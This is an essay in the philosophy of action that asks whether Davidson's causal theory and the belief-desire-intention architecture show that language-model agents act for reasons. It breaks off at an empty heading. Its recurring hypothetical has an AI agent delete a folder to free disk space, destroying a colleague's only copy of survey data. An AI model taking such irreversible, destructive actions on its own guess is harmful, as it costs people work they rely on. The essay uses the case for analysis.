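# The Causal Theory of Action and Deviant Causal Chains in AI Behavior

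## What the causal theory of action says, and what it is asked to explain in AI

The causal theory of action is the view that an event counts as an action because of the way the agent's mental states caused it. For example, someone wants a haircut, believes she can get one at the barber's shop, and walks there. The walk is something she does, rather than something that happens to her, because her desire and belief caused it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume held earlier versions, in which desires or acts of will were the causes. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, gave the theory its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Its defenders developed it for adult human beings. Language models now run commands, edit files and send messages, which raises the question of whether any of this is action in the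 theory's sense.

Discussions usually start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's question in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) about what is left when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. On the common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives along with doubts about it, the question contrasts two events that look alike. An arm may go up because its owner is hailing a taxi, or because somebody has tickled the owner during sleep. The movement is the same in both cases, so causal theorists look for the difference in what led to it. Critics object that looking for a remainder assumes that raising an arm consists of a movement plus some further ingredient. Several philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe, a contemporary of Davidson who wrote *Intention* (1957), deny that actions can be divided in this way.

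### One event under several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room, and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. The man's desire to turn on the light explains his action under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". An action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man and there is only one killing.

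In "Agency" (1971), Davidson made this into a test. A person is the agent of an event if and only if what the person did was intentional under at least one description, in which case it counts as an intentional action. The verb "spill" can apply whether or not the person acted, and the test distinguishes the two cases. Someone who empties a cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, has spilled the coffee, and the spilling is an action because the emptying was intentional. If another person jogs the drinker's hand, we may still say that the drinker spilled the coffee, but the spilling is not the drinker's action because it is not intentional under any description.

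In one example, an officer presses a button to have a steward bring him tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, even though he didn't mean to. If a wave had thrown him against the button instead, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent of its sinking. An event can therefore be an action even if nobody intended its result.

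People do many things by doing other things. The man illuminates the room by turning on the light, turns on the light by flipping the switch, and flips the switch by moving his finger. Moving his finger is a basic action, meaning that he doesn't do it by doing something else. Illuminating the room is non-basic. The term "basic" comes from Arthur Danto, while Davidson calls such actions "primitive". Danto held that a basic action such as moving a hand causes a second action, such as moving a stone. Davidson replied with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a further action, caused by the movement of her hand, then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, and she would still have something to do after emptying the vial. But she has nothing left to do, even though the poison has yet to take effect. The killing is the movement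 of her hand, described in terms of one of its effects.

Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a note added in 1979, he said this sentence is misleading on its own, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. He used "bodily movement" broadly to include standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he called these examples difficult and set them aside.

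Other philosophers count actions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alvin Goldman holds that flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are two actions, and that the intentional one generates the other. Hornsby, in *Anomalousness*, takes talk of different descriptions of an action to be talk about the different things the agent did. The causal theory is compatible with any of these views, because on all of them the unintentional deed depends on an intentional one.

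### The formula and its blank

Davidson's account of what makes an action intentional under a description begins with what he called a primary reason. A primary reason pairs a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind with a belief that the action, under that description, is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty, an aesthetic principle or a passing whim. In the light-switch example, the man wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping this switch will do it.

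Such a pair rationalizes the action in the technical sense, which means it shows what counted in the action's favor from the agent's point of view. The agent need not think the action worth doing. Davidson imagined a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. The belief in the pair presents the action under a particular description, and Ferrero, in *Intention*, points out that the primary reason therefore determines under which descriptions the action is intentional. The man who alerted the burglar had no want or belief about a burglar, so he did not alert him intentionally.

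A person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet do it for a different reason, and this led Davidson to add that the primary reason must be the action's cause. The theory then comes to a single formula:

> An event is an intentional action if and only if states of the agent that rationalize it cause it in the right way.

If a sleeper's arm rises because someone tickles him, the movement fails the test because none of his wants or beliefs caused it. The last four words exclude stranger cases, such as that of Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by this wish that his grip loosens.

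Later versions of the theory add intention as a link between reasons and action. In 1963 Davidson denied that there was any such state as an intention; to mention the intention with which someone acted was only to redescribe the action in terms of its reason. By "Intending" (1978) he had changed his mind. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever touching a board, so there can be an intention with no action to redescribe. He came to identify intentions with all-out judgments in favour of acting, as distinct from judgments that an action is desirable in some respect. Michael Bratman made the related point that desires do not settle whether a person will act. Someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a visit to the dentist may stay at home indefinitely until they intend to go.

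David Velleman described the "standard story" of action as a chain in which desire and belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement of the body. On this version, both causal links have to run in the right way, and anyone looking for action in an unfamiliar system has to find an intention as well as a desire and a belief.

Everything in this chain is a state or an event. Davidson conceded to his critics that a standing state causes something only when some event sets it off. A structural defect can cause a bridge to collapse, but if the defect was there for years, some other event must have triggered the collapse that day. A driver who raises an arm to signal may have wanted all along to arrive safely, but noticing that the turn is near causes the arm to go up. The agent is not a further cause in the chain. The theory therefore implies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia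 of Philosophy, that a being can act if it has the right functional organization, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. This condition does not require muscles or neurons, so the theory might apply to machines.

The formula is hard to apply to any case, however, because Davidson did not offer it as a complete analysis. He says in a note to the 1963 paper that its two conditions, the rationalizing pair and the causal link, are not jointly sufficient. He hoped at first that someone could state sufficient conditions, but in "Freedom to Act" (1973) he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. Ferrero thinks this did not trouble Davidson's own position, since Davidson held that psychological explanation does not reduce to causal law and so had no reason to expect a purely causal account of the right way.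 Many of his successors have still wanted the reduction. Until somebody supplies it, people rely on intuition to judge whether a human's attitudes caused an action "in the right way", and those intuitions are much weaker for a language model.

### How a language-model agent produces behavior

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers, which the network then transforms through many layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are its activations. Its weights determine how it transforms the lists. They are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

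At the end of the series the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds this token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred rounds or more. In the usual design, only the text and some stored activations that the network computed from it carry over from one round to the next. Storing the activations saves the network from computing them again.

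So far the process produces only text. To turn a model into what engineers call an agent, developers describe the available tools and the format for using them in the prompt, the text the model starts from. When part of the output fits that format, it is a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out as a command, for instance by running code or sending a message. The software then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer with no further tool call or the software stops the loop.

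Calling an AI system an "agent," as engineers do, does not establish that it acts. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, observes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but does not argue that artificial systems act. Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a given stretch of its behavior is something it does or something that merely happens to it. Philosophers of action rarely need to separate the two. Nobody seriously doubts that healthy adults can act, so philosophers have gone straight to sorting their behavior. For AI, Wong argues, the first question has priority, although no one can answer it without some idea of which behavior would count as the system's actions.

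### A deleted folder

Suppose an administrator tells such a system to free up disk space on a machine. The model outputs a tool call to list the folders by size. The software runs it and returns a listing, in which a folder named "old_exports" takes up 40 gigabytes. In a few lines of reasoning, the model writes that the folder looks like leftover output and that removing it will free the most space. It then writes a command to delete the folder. The software runs it, and a further check shows 40 more gigabytes free. The folder held the only copy of a colleague's survey data, but this fact appeared nowhere in the text.

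Like the flipping of the switch, the event has several descriptions. It was the output of a string of tokens, the issuing of a delete command, the deletion of a folder, the freeing of 40 gigabytes and the destruction of a colleague's data. If it was intentional under any of these descriptions, then by Davidson's test the system destroyed the data, though unintentionally, just as the man unintentionally alerted the burglar. Otherwise, the loss of the data was not the system's action, and the system is in the same position as the officer whom the wave threw against the button.

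Writing the command is the nearest counterpart to moving a finger, since the system deletes the folder by writing the command and does not seem to write the command by doing anything else. One might object that it writes the command by producing one token after another. Davidson answered a similar objection about speech by noting that speakers cannot say which muscles they use, yet they know what they are doing under the description "moving my mouth in just the way needed to produce these words." Someone could likewise describe the separate tokens as whatever output the command needs. But the parallel holds only if something in the system bears on the command as a whole, and knowing that the system produces one token after another does not settle whether anything does.

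For the deletion to satisfy the formula, something in or about the system must favour freeing space, and something must present deleting this folder as a way to do so. Later versions also require an intention to delete. A reason-state is any state of an AI system that someone proposes for one of these roles. One candidate is the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it produces the command. One pattern in them might represent the goal, and another might represent the folder as disposable. A second candidate is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as reasoning before its answer or tool call. In the example, it contains sentences that read like a statement of the belief, and the network computes the command from text that includes them. A third is the administrator's instruction, which states the goal explicitly and stays in the prompt throughout.

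The last candidates are the tendencies that training has left in the weights, perhaps to comply with requests of this sort and to treat folders with such names as clutter. They persist from one task to the next, like the lasting traits of character that Davidson counted among the favourable attitudes. The same command may depend on all of the candidates, but they do not all play the same causal role. A tendency in the weights is a standing condition, like the defect in the bridge, and needs an event to set it off. Here the event could be the arrival of the folder listing in the text, much as the driver's arm goes up when the driver notices the turn.

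## Why reasons must be causes, and whether AI systems have states that could be reasons

When Davidson claimed in 1963 that reasons are causes, he was opposing philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, including A. I. Melden and Stuart Hampshire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melden held that citing someone's motive makes an action intelligible by describing more fully what the person is doing. If we learn that a driver wants to signal a turn, we can see the raised arm as a signal. Davidson agreed that reasons make actions intelligible but, unlike Melden, thought the driver's desire to signal could also cause the arm to rise.

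### The logical connection argument

Melden's main argument that it could not starts from David Hume's account of causation:

1. Causes and effects are logically independent, so the existence of one never follows by logic from the existence of the other.
2. Reasons and the actions they explain are not logically independent. A driver does not count as intentionally signalling a turn unless the driver wants or intends to signal.
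3. Therefore, reasons are not causes of the actions they explain.

Davidson replied that premise 1 is about events, while premise 2 is about how we describe them. Red skin counts as a sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, so calling it a sunburn logically implies that exposure. But the exposure and the burn are still separate events, and the first caused the second. Similarly, the description "signalling intentionally" may imply that the driver had a certain want, but the want and the movement of the arm remain separate. The sentence "the event that caused the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. Annette Baier, then publishing as Annette Stoop, had pointed out similar problems with the argument in 1962.

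### Davidson's Challenge

The sunburn example shows only that reasons can be causes. To argue that they must be, Davidson relied on the fact that people often have more than one reason for what they do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both from Gus the Barber. Each desire, together with the matching belief, rationalizes a trip to Gus's shop. Suppose Larry goes only for the haircut. Because both reasons favour the same trip, we cannot tell from the reasons or the trip alone which one he acted on. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another account of the difference between a reason Larry merely had and the one he acted on. This demand is known as Davidson's Challenge.

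A small change to the disk-space example produces the same problem for an AI system. Suppose the administrator asks the system to free up space and also to remove old exports of personal data, as company rules require. The large folder "old_exports" looks like such an export, so deleting it fits both goals, and the system deletes it. It could have done so to free space, to follow the privacy rule, or for both reasons, and knowing which helps predict what it will do next. If it acted only to free space, it will probably leave a tiny export of personal data alone, and it may delete a large folder with nothing personal in it.

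Even if disk space is the only reason given in the chain of thought, the system may have deleted the folder because of the privacy rule. Similarly, Larry might talk about his hair all the way to the shop and still be going for the soda. Removing one instruction and running the system again may not show which reason was the cause. If the system still deletes the folder when nobody has mentioned disk space, the goal of freeing space may still have caused the first deletion, with the privacy rule taking over its role in the second run. Larry, too, might have gone to Gus's for the soda if he had not needed a haircut, even if the haircut was his actual reason for going. A causal theorist therefore has to ask what produced the command in the actual run, as well as what would have happened otherwise. Some of Davidson's opponents think that facts about what would have happened can meet the Challenge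 without appealing to causes.

### Goals that are only tendencies

Suppose an engineer explains the deletion by saying that the system has the goal of freeing space and, when asked what that means, says that it tends to output commands that free space. Her explanation is then that the system output a space-freeing command because it tends to output such commands. Melden's argument regains some force here, and the sunburn example does not answer it. We can identify exposure to the sun without mentioning burns, for example by how long someone lay on the beach, so the exposure and the burn are distinct and one can cause the other. The engineer has identified only a pattern of output that includes the deletion. Her remark is useful because it implies that the deletion was not a fluke, but it does not identify a cause.

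Some established theories of desire come close to the engineer's definition. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This is less empty than the engineer's definition because it connects desire with belief, so the same desire leads to different acts in someone with different beliefs. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good enough sense of its behavior. Davidson was an interpretationist, which seems to conflict with his claim that reasons are causes. He reconciled the two by holding that every mental event is also a physical event, and that physical events have causes and effects however we interpret them. An interpretationist could likewise say that the system's having the goal is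 some event in the network. But to cite that event as the cause of the deletion, we would need to identify it, and we can't do that from the behavior alone.

The difficulty disappears if researchers can identify the goal by something other than the output they want to explain. They might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a prompt asks for more disk space, whatever the wording, and that is present before the model writes any command. Such a pattern might have no effect on the command, so finding that it does would be a real discovery. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, and combines tests of behavior with analysis of a model's internal representations. It studies a language-model agent that has to reach a goal in a two-dimensional grid. Comparing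 the agent's moves with the best possible moves can show how reliably it heads for the goal, but only the internal analysis could identify a state that causes it to do so.

### Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are representations inside the head and that they must meet three conditions. They must be semantically evaluable, meaning that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

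Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that some AI systems meet these conditions. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that stores the agent's goals, observations and plans as English sentences. The program selects the relevant sentences and feeds them to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. The stored sentences have meanings and affect what the agent does, and we can predict its behavior by treating them as its beliefs and desires.

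Other theories are stricter. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing something, so on his view an unconscious system could be at most a borderline believer. Fodor's conditions may also be too weak. The administrator's instruction to free up space meets them about as well as the sentences in Smallville do, since the system can satisfy it or fail to, it affects the output, and the resulting behavior makes sense in light of it. But an instruction normally gives an agent a desire rather than being one. A person can carry a note that reads "you want to give a party" without wanting to give one. If a sentence in a file is ever a desire, it must be because of what the rest of the system does with it, so we have to look at the model that reads it.

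Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for representations in the network's activations. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A separate program used the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, the model's predictions of the next move changed accordingly. The activations therefore carry information about the board and have causal powers.

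The evidence on Fodor's third condition is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that permits some moves and not others, so a model of the game may not amount to a model of the physical world. They also cite a study by Musker and Pavlick of how GPT-4 applies words such as "mop". People deciding whether something is a mop consider what it was made for, but give more weight to its physical structure and how someone uses it. GPT-4's judgments followed much the same pattern, but Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that the model reasons about causes as people do.

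### Unstable desires

A primary reason requires a desire as well as a belief, so even accurate beliefs would not be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations but leave open whether the models have desires. A user's prompt sets the goals of a typical agent, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training also leaves a model with a mix of tendencies and no clear order of priority among them. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a prompt can lead to very different behavior.

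Some of these doubts matter less to the causal theory than others. Davidson counted passing whims among the favourable attitudes, so a desire need not outlast the act it causes. A desire can also originate outside the agent, as when a waiter brings soup because a customer's order gave him the desire to do so. Instability is a more serious problem. If the system deletes the folder when the administrator writes "free up space" but not when she writes "make some room", it is doubtful that a desire for more space caused the deletion, because both requests ask for the same thing.

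Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session with a model might produce a separate agent with its own desires, which would explain why a chatbot that writes poetry one day plays chess to win the next. But this would not explain why two requests with the same meaning should produce agents with different desires. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied outputs. The wording of a request could then matter as evidence of what the user wants. But then the system deleted the folder to please the administrator, and freeing space was only a means to that.

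### Intention-like states

Later versions of the causal theory also require an intention. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for intentions in language models in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?". In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put beer there. The belief is supposed to fit the world, while the intention leads the person to change it.

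Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarize the five features of intention that Williams uses:

- **Directive function:** an intention has the function of making the world match its content.
- **Temporal distance:** it can concern something well in the future.
- **Abstraction:** it can leave open exactly how the agent will carry it out.
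- **Commitment:** it resists reconsideration and has to cohere with the agent's other intentions.
- **Planning:** it has a place in a wider system of plans.

Williams tests two kinds of internal representation against this list. The first is the "function vector", which represents a task. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, certain components of the network lead the model to perform the same task on a new word. Researchers can combine the average outputs of these components into a function vector. The second is the "output feature", a pattern that directly affects the probability of particular tokens. In one model, for example, features for possible rhyming words became active before the model wrote the line that would end in the rhyme.

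Both candidates do well on abstraction and plausibly have a directive function. They can also concern output at least ten tokens ahead, which is about the length of a short delete command. Commitment and planning are more doubtful. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" as its rhyme may still write a line that would suit "cat", and the representation of "cat" influences the line. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the result is mixed, since the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ones. Williams suggests in the interview that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer, since a state can have some features of an intention and lack others.

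Friedman and Duede are less sure that the rhyming case counts against commitment. People often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a fallback open. Someone driving to a restaurant that may be full might choose a route that passes another one, even though she has made up her mind where to go. The word "cat" might be a similar fallback, or a sign that the model had not settled on anything. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers cannot tell which by examining the features in isolation, and have to observe how the whole system behaves as its circumstances change.

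### Sceptical arguments

Some people attribute human-like capacities to language models, while others see shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this dispute to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. The sceptics deny different things, and their arguments bear on different kinds of states that could be reasons.

Friedman and Duede question the evidence that AI systems have beliefs. Researchers have trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. But a classifier might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as agreement among experts. One classifier failed on sentences containing negations, although later work has overcome many such problems. Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a model might accept things without believing them. A defence lawyer can accept for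 the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and build her case on it, whatever she privately believes. Acceptance guides behavior much as belief does, but it varies with the practical stakes and need not follow the evidence. Current classifiers are too crude to distinguish the two.

This is a serious objection to claims about belief, but it may be compatible with the causal theory. A lawyer who calls an alibi witness acts intentionally, and what she accepts is part of her reason for calling him. If a model merely accepts that the folder is disposable, that acceptance could still combine with a desire to free space to form a reason.

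Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the sentence "this folder looks like leftover output" in a model's chain of thought is neither true nor false, so it fails Fodor's requirement of semantic evaluability and cannot be a belief. The argument does not rule out beliefs in the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French still has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when that person says them.

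Another possibility is that the words have meaning but get it entirely from people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism". On this view, language models are technologies for transmitting human content, like printing presses or photocopiers. Even a new sentence may get its meaning from the human writing in the model's training data. The remark about the folder could then be meaningful without expressing any belief of the system's. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against the objection that models write new text, but argue that it has trouble with novel reference, where a model introduces a new name for something, because there is no earlier human use of the name for the model to pass on.

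Even if a system's activations represent a goal, that goal might not be the system's own. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have written the text so far, and that these representations influence what it writes next. A novelist represents her characters' goals, and this affects what she has them say, but she doesn't rob a bank because one of them wants money. The model might similarly represent what a helpful assistant would want without wanting it. Andreas regards such representations as possible building blocks for systems that act intentionally. The comparison with the novelist is weaker when a model has tools, because when the "assistant" decides to delete a folder, the software actually deletes it, and the model then responds to the result. A sceptic could answer that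 tools change only the consequences of the output, not the kind of state that produced it.

### Whether the algorithm does all the causing

A more general objection would apply even if researchers found states meeting every condition above. The weights, the text and the rule for choosing tokens already account for each token of the command, so there seems to be nothing left for a goal to do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that we can also describe human beings as physical systems in which neurons fire and chemical processes take place, yet people still vote and go to work for reasons. Similarly, a computer can be running a spreadsheet even though we can also describe the electricity in its microchips. Which description we should use depends on what we want to explain.

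List counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action if two conditions hold:

1. If the person did not have the state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

His example is an intention to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention he would not raise his arm, and with it he would raise his arm even if the circumstances were slightly different. The exact state of his brain is too fine-grained to play this role, because a slightly different pattern of neural firing could have realized the same intention, and his arm would still have gone up.

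The same reasoning could apply to the deleted folder. The model would almost certainly write the same command if someone changed a single activation in the tenth decimal place, but it might not if someone removed the goal of freeing space. If it did not, the goal, rather than the exact activations, would make the difference to the deletion. Where the software picks tokens at random, condition 2 can hold only with a certain probability. List thinks that whether a system meets his conditions depends on whether its goals and representations sometimes explain its actions better than its algorithm does, and he does not claim to have shown that current systems meet them.

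His conditions are informative only if we can identify the goal independently of the output. Under the engineer's definition, the conditions hold almost automatically, since a system with no tendency to delete such folders would not have deleted this one. They also fail to settle some cases of Davidson's Challenge. If Larry would have gone to Gus's for the soda anyway, his desire for a haircut does not meet condition 1, even though it is the reason he went. And a state can meet both conditions without causing an action in the right way. Davidson's climber would have held on if he had not wanted to be rid of the man on his rope, and the same wish might unnerve him on any similar climb. The wish determines whether his grip loosens, but he does not loosen it intentionally.

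## Programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, an older design for AI programs, programmers write beliefs, desires and intentions into the program as separate stores of data. This makes the program's reasons easy to locate, whereas anyone looking for reasons in a language model has to search among states that nobody designed to be reasons. A BDI program comes close to implementing the causal theory of action, because its stored beliefs and desires lead to a stored intention, which leads to a command. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, also connects BDI with Davidson's requirement that reasons cause actions in the right way.

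### From Bratman's plans to working software

The design comes from Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to an intention, because intentions have a separate role in reasoning. Someone who has decided to attend an afternoon meeting stops weighing whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores invitations that would clash with it, and makes her other plans assuming she will attend.

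An agent with unlimited computing power could do without such commitments and recalculate the best action at every moment. Real agents need time to calculate, and their circumstances may change in the meantime. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, therefore proposed a design in which an agent's existing plans limit how much it has to consider. The plans can be partial. For example, an agent may decide to buy a book without yet deciding how to pay for it. One component generates ways to complete a partial plan, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A filter removes options that are incompatible with existing plans, and the agent weighs only those that remain.

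Because agents make plans on incomplete information, the filter needs exceptions. A "filter override" specifies when the agent should consider an incompatible option. The paper illustrates this with Rosie, a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. If Rosie arrives and finds that the contrast is turned off, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, since adjusting the contrast is far cheaper. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, repair may be slightly better than replacement, but the improvement may not justify the time spent comparing the two. Bratman and colleagues argue that no agent can be designed to reconsider exactly when doing so is worthwhile, since an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change could make the change without deliberating.

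In 1990, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* formalized commitment in logic, building intentions out of "persistent goals". Creel's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005) describes a persistent goal as one that the agent believes it has not yet achieved and keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that one of Cohen and Levesque's theorems implies that such goals come about even if the agent does not try to bring them about. A causal theorist would have the same complaint, because an agent can keep a goal until it comes true without making it come true. Creel's repair is to define an intention as a commitment together with an expectation.

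Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connected this kind of logic with working software. Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. One agent works out the order in which aircraft should land and keeps to that order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one cannot meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone does not make it work out a new order. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A blindly committed agent would refuse any change of belief or desire that conflicted with its commitments, while an open-minded agent would allow changes in either to end its commitments.

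### The control loop

A BDI program runs the same few steps over and over. The version below simplifies Rao and Georgeff's loop and adds the filter from the 1988 design:

```
repeat
    update beliefs from new events
    options := plans that suit current beliefs and desires
    remove options that clash with current intentions,
        unless an override applies
    choose among the remaining options and store the choice
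        as an intention
    execute the next step of an intention
    reconsider: drop intentions that are achieved or impossible
```

The options come from a library of plans that the programmers wrote. Each plan has a triggering event and a precondition that must hold before the program can use the plan. This fits Davidson's concession that a standing state causes something only when an event sets it off.

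Suppose a BDI program, rather than a language model, receives the administrator's request to free up disk space. Its programmers gave it a rule that any folder unchanged for a year is leftover output. The program already has an intention to send a folder named "logs" to an auditor that evening.

| Step | What happens | Stored item that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs | The program records "old_exports" and "logs" as large leftover folders | The folder listing in the queue of events |
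| Generate options | It proposes deleting either folder | The desire for free space, the beliefs about the folders, and a plan for deleting leftovers |
| Filter | It rules out deleting "logs" | The intention to send "logs" to the auditor |
| Commit | It stores an intention to delete "old_exports" | The desire for free space and the one remaining option |
| Execute | It issues the delete command | The intention to delete "old_exports" |
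| Reconsider | It drops the intention | The new belief that the folder is gone |

The colleague still loses her survey data. But the program's stores contain nothing about the data, so if the items in them count as reasons, the program deleted the folder intentionally and destroyed the data unintentionally.

An engineer could also use the stored items to meet Davidson's Challenge, which she could not do from behavior alone. In Rao and Georgeff's practical system, an intention is stored as a stack of plans, each serving the one above it. If two requests were both reasons for the deletion, she could check the stack to see which one had led to it. She could also find the intention before the program issued any command, so citing it would not merely restate the program's tendency to delete folders.

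### When a fault produces the right command

The design also specifies the route from intention to act. Only the execute step should issue commands, and only because of a stored intention. Davidson despaired of spelling out such a route, and specifying one in a design does not guarantee that the program will follow it. A fault can produce a deviant causal chain, in which a fitting reason causes a fitting event but the agent does not bring the event about intentionally.

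Suppose the program keeps a log of its intentions for the administrator to read. When it stores the intention to delete "old_exports", it passes the text of the command to a separate logging tool. Because of a programming error, the tool runs the command instead of logging it, and the folder disappears before the program reaches the execute step. The intention causes the deletion it called for, and not by coincidence, since the tool would have deleted whichever folder the intention named. Even so, the program does not carry out its intention. If news had arrived in the meantime that somebody needed the folder, the program would have had no chance to reconsider.

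The specification gives us a reason to call this a fault, but it does not prevent the fault. We lack that reason for Davidson's climber, who has no specification. Rao and Georgeff describe methods for proving that an agent specified in their logic will behave as required. They also say that the ideal version of their loop depends on procedures that no computer can carry out, so the working systems simplify it. Rao (1996) reported that a large gap remained between theory and practice, with working systems treating beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures rather than as operators of the logic. Even with a proof about the logic, the logging tool could still contain an error.

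A program may also operate correctly even though its intention does not cause its action in the right way. Suppose the engineers discover the logging error, like how quickly it frees up space, and write it into the specification. The intention leads to the deletion by the same route as before, but the route is no longer a fault. It would be strange if editing a document made such a deletion intentional. One could reply that a program's proper working depends on what its designers want. But then whether the route is right depends on people outside the system, and a causal theorist would need a different account for human beings, who have no designers.

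The reconsider step has a similar weakness. If a colleague clears out another folder before the program executes its command, the disk may have enough free space anyway, and the program will then drop its desire for space as satisfied. Rao and Georgeff's loop removes successful desires without checking whether the program's own actions satisfied them.

### Whether the labels mean anything

Renaming the program's three stores "table 1", "table 2" and "table 3" would not change which folder it deletes. A sceptic concludes that words such as "belief" and "intention" in the code do not show whether the program has a mind. Rao and Georgeff define beliefs by function rather than by label, as the component that holds information about the environment, which could be a database or a single variable. They keep the data structures separate for practical reasons, such as easier maintenance.

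Functionalists reply that a state is an intention because of the role it plays. Under its new name, "table 3" would still prompt a search for means, exclude incompatible options and persist until the program achieved its goal or found it impossible. Bratman assigned these functions to intentions, and they include the commitment and planning that were most doubtful in Williams's study of language models. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held a related view. In a passage Creel quotes, he wrote that ascribing an intention to a machine is legitimate when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person."

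By McCarthy's standard, the program has a stronger claim to intentions than to beliefs. To make their system fast enough, Rao and Georgeff allowed it to store only simple statements about the present, with no "or" and no "if". The program can record that "old_exports" is leftover output, but not that it is either leftover output or somebody's only copy, the thought that would make a person hesitate. A person who believes a folder is leftover also expects that nobody will miss it and would be surprised by a complaint. Hardly any of this is true of the program. The functional reply therefore makes it plausible that the program has something like intentions, but its beliefs remain much more limited than ours.

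In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman suggested that an approach based more purely on consequences might suit the design of an artificial planner, though he rejected it as a theory of rationality for people. A good design for a planning program may therefore not be a good model of human intention.

### Plans kept as written text

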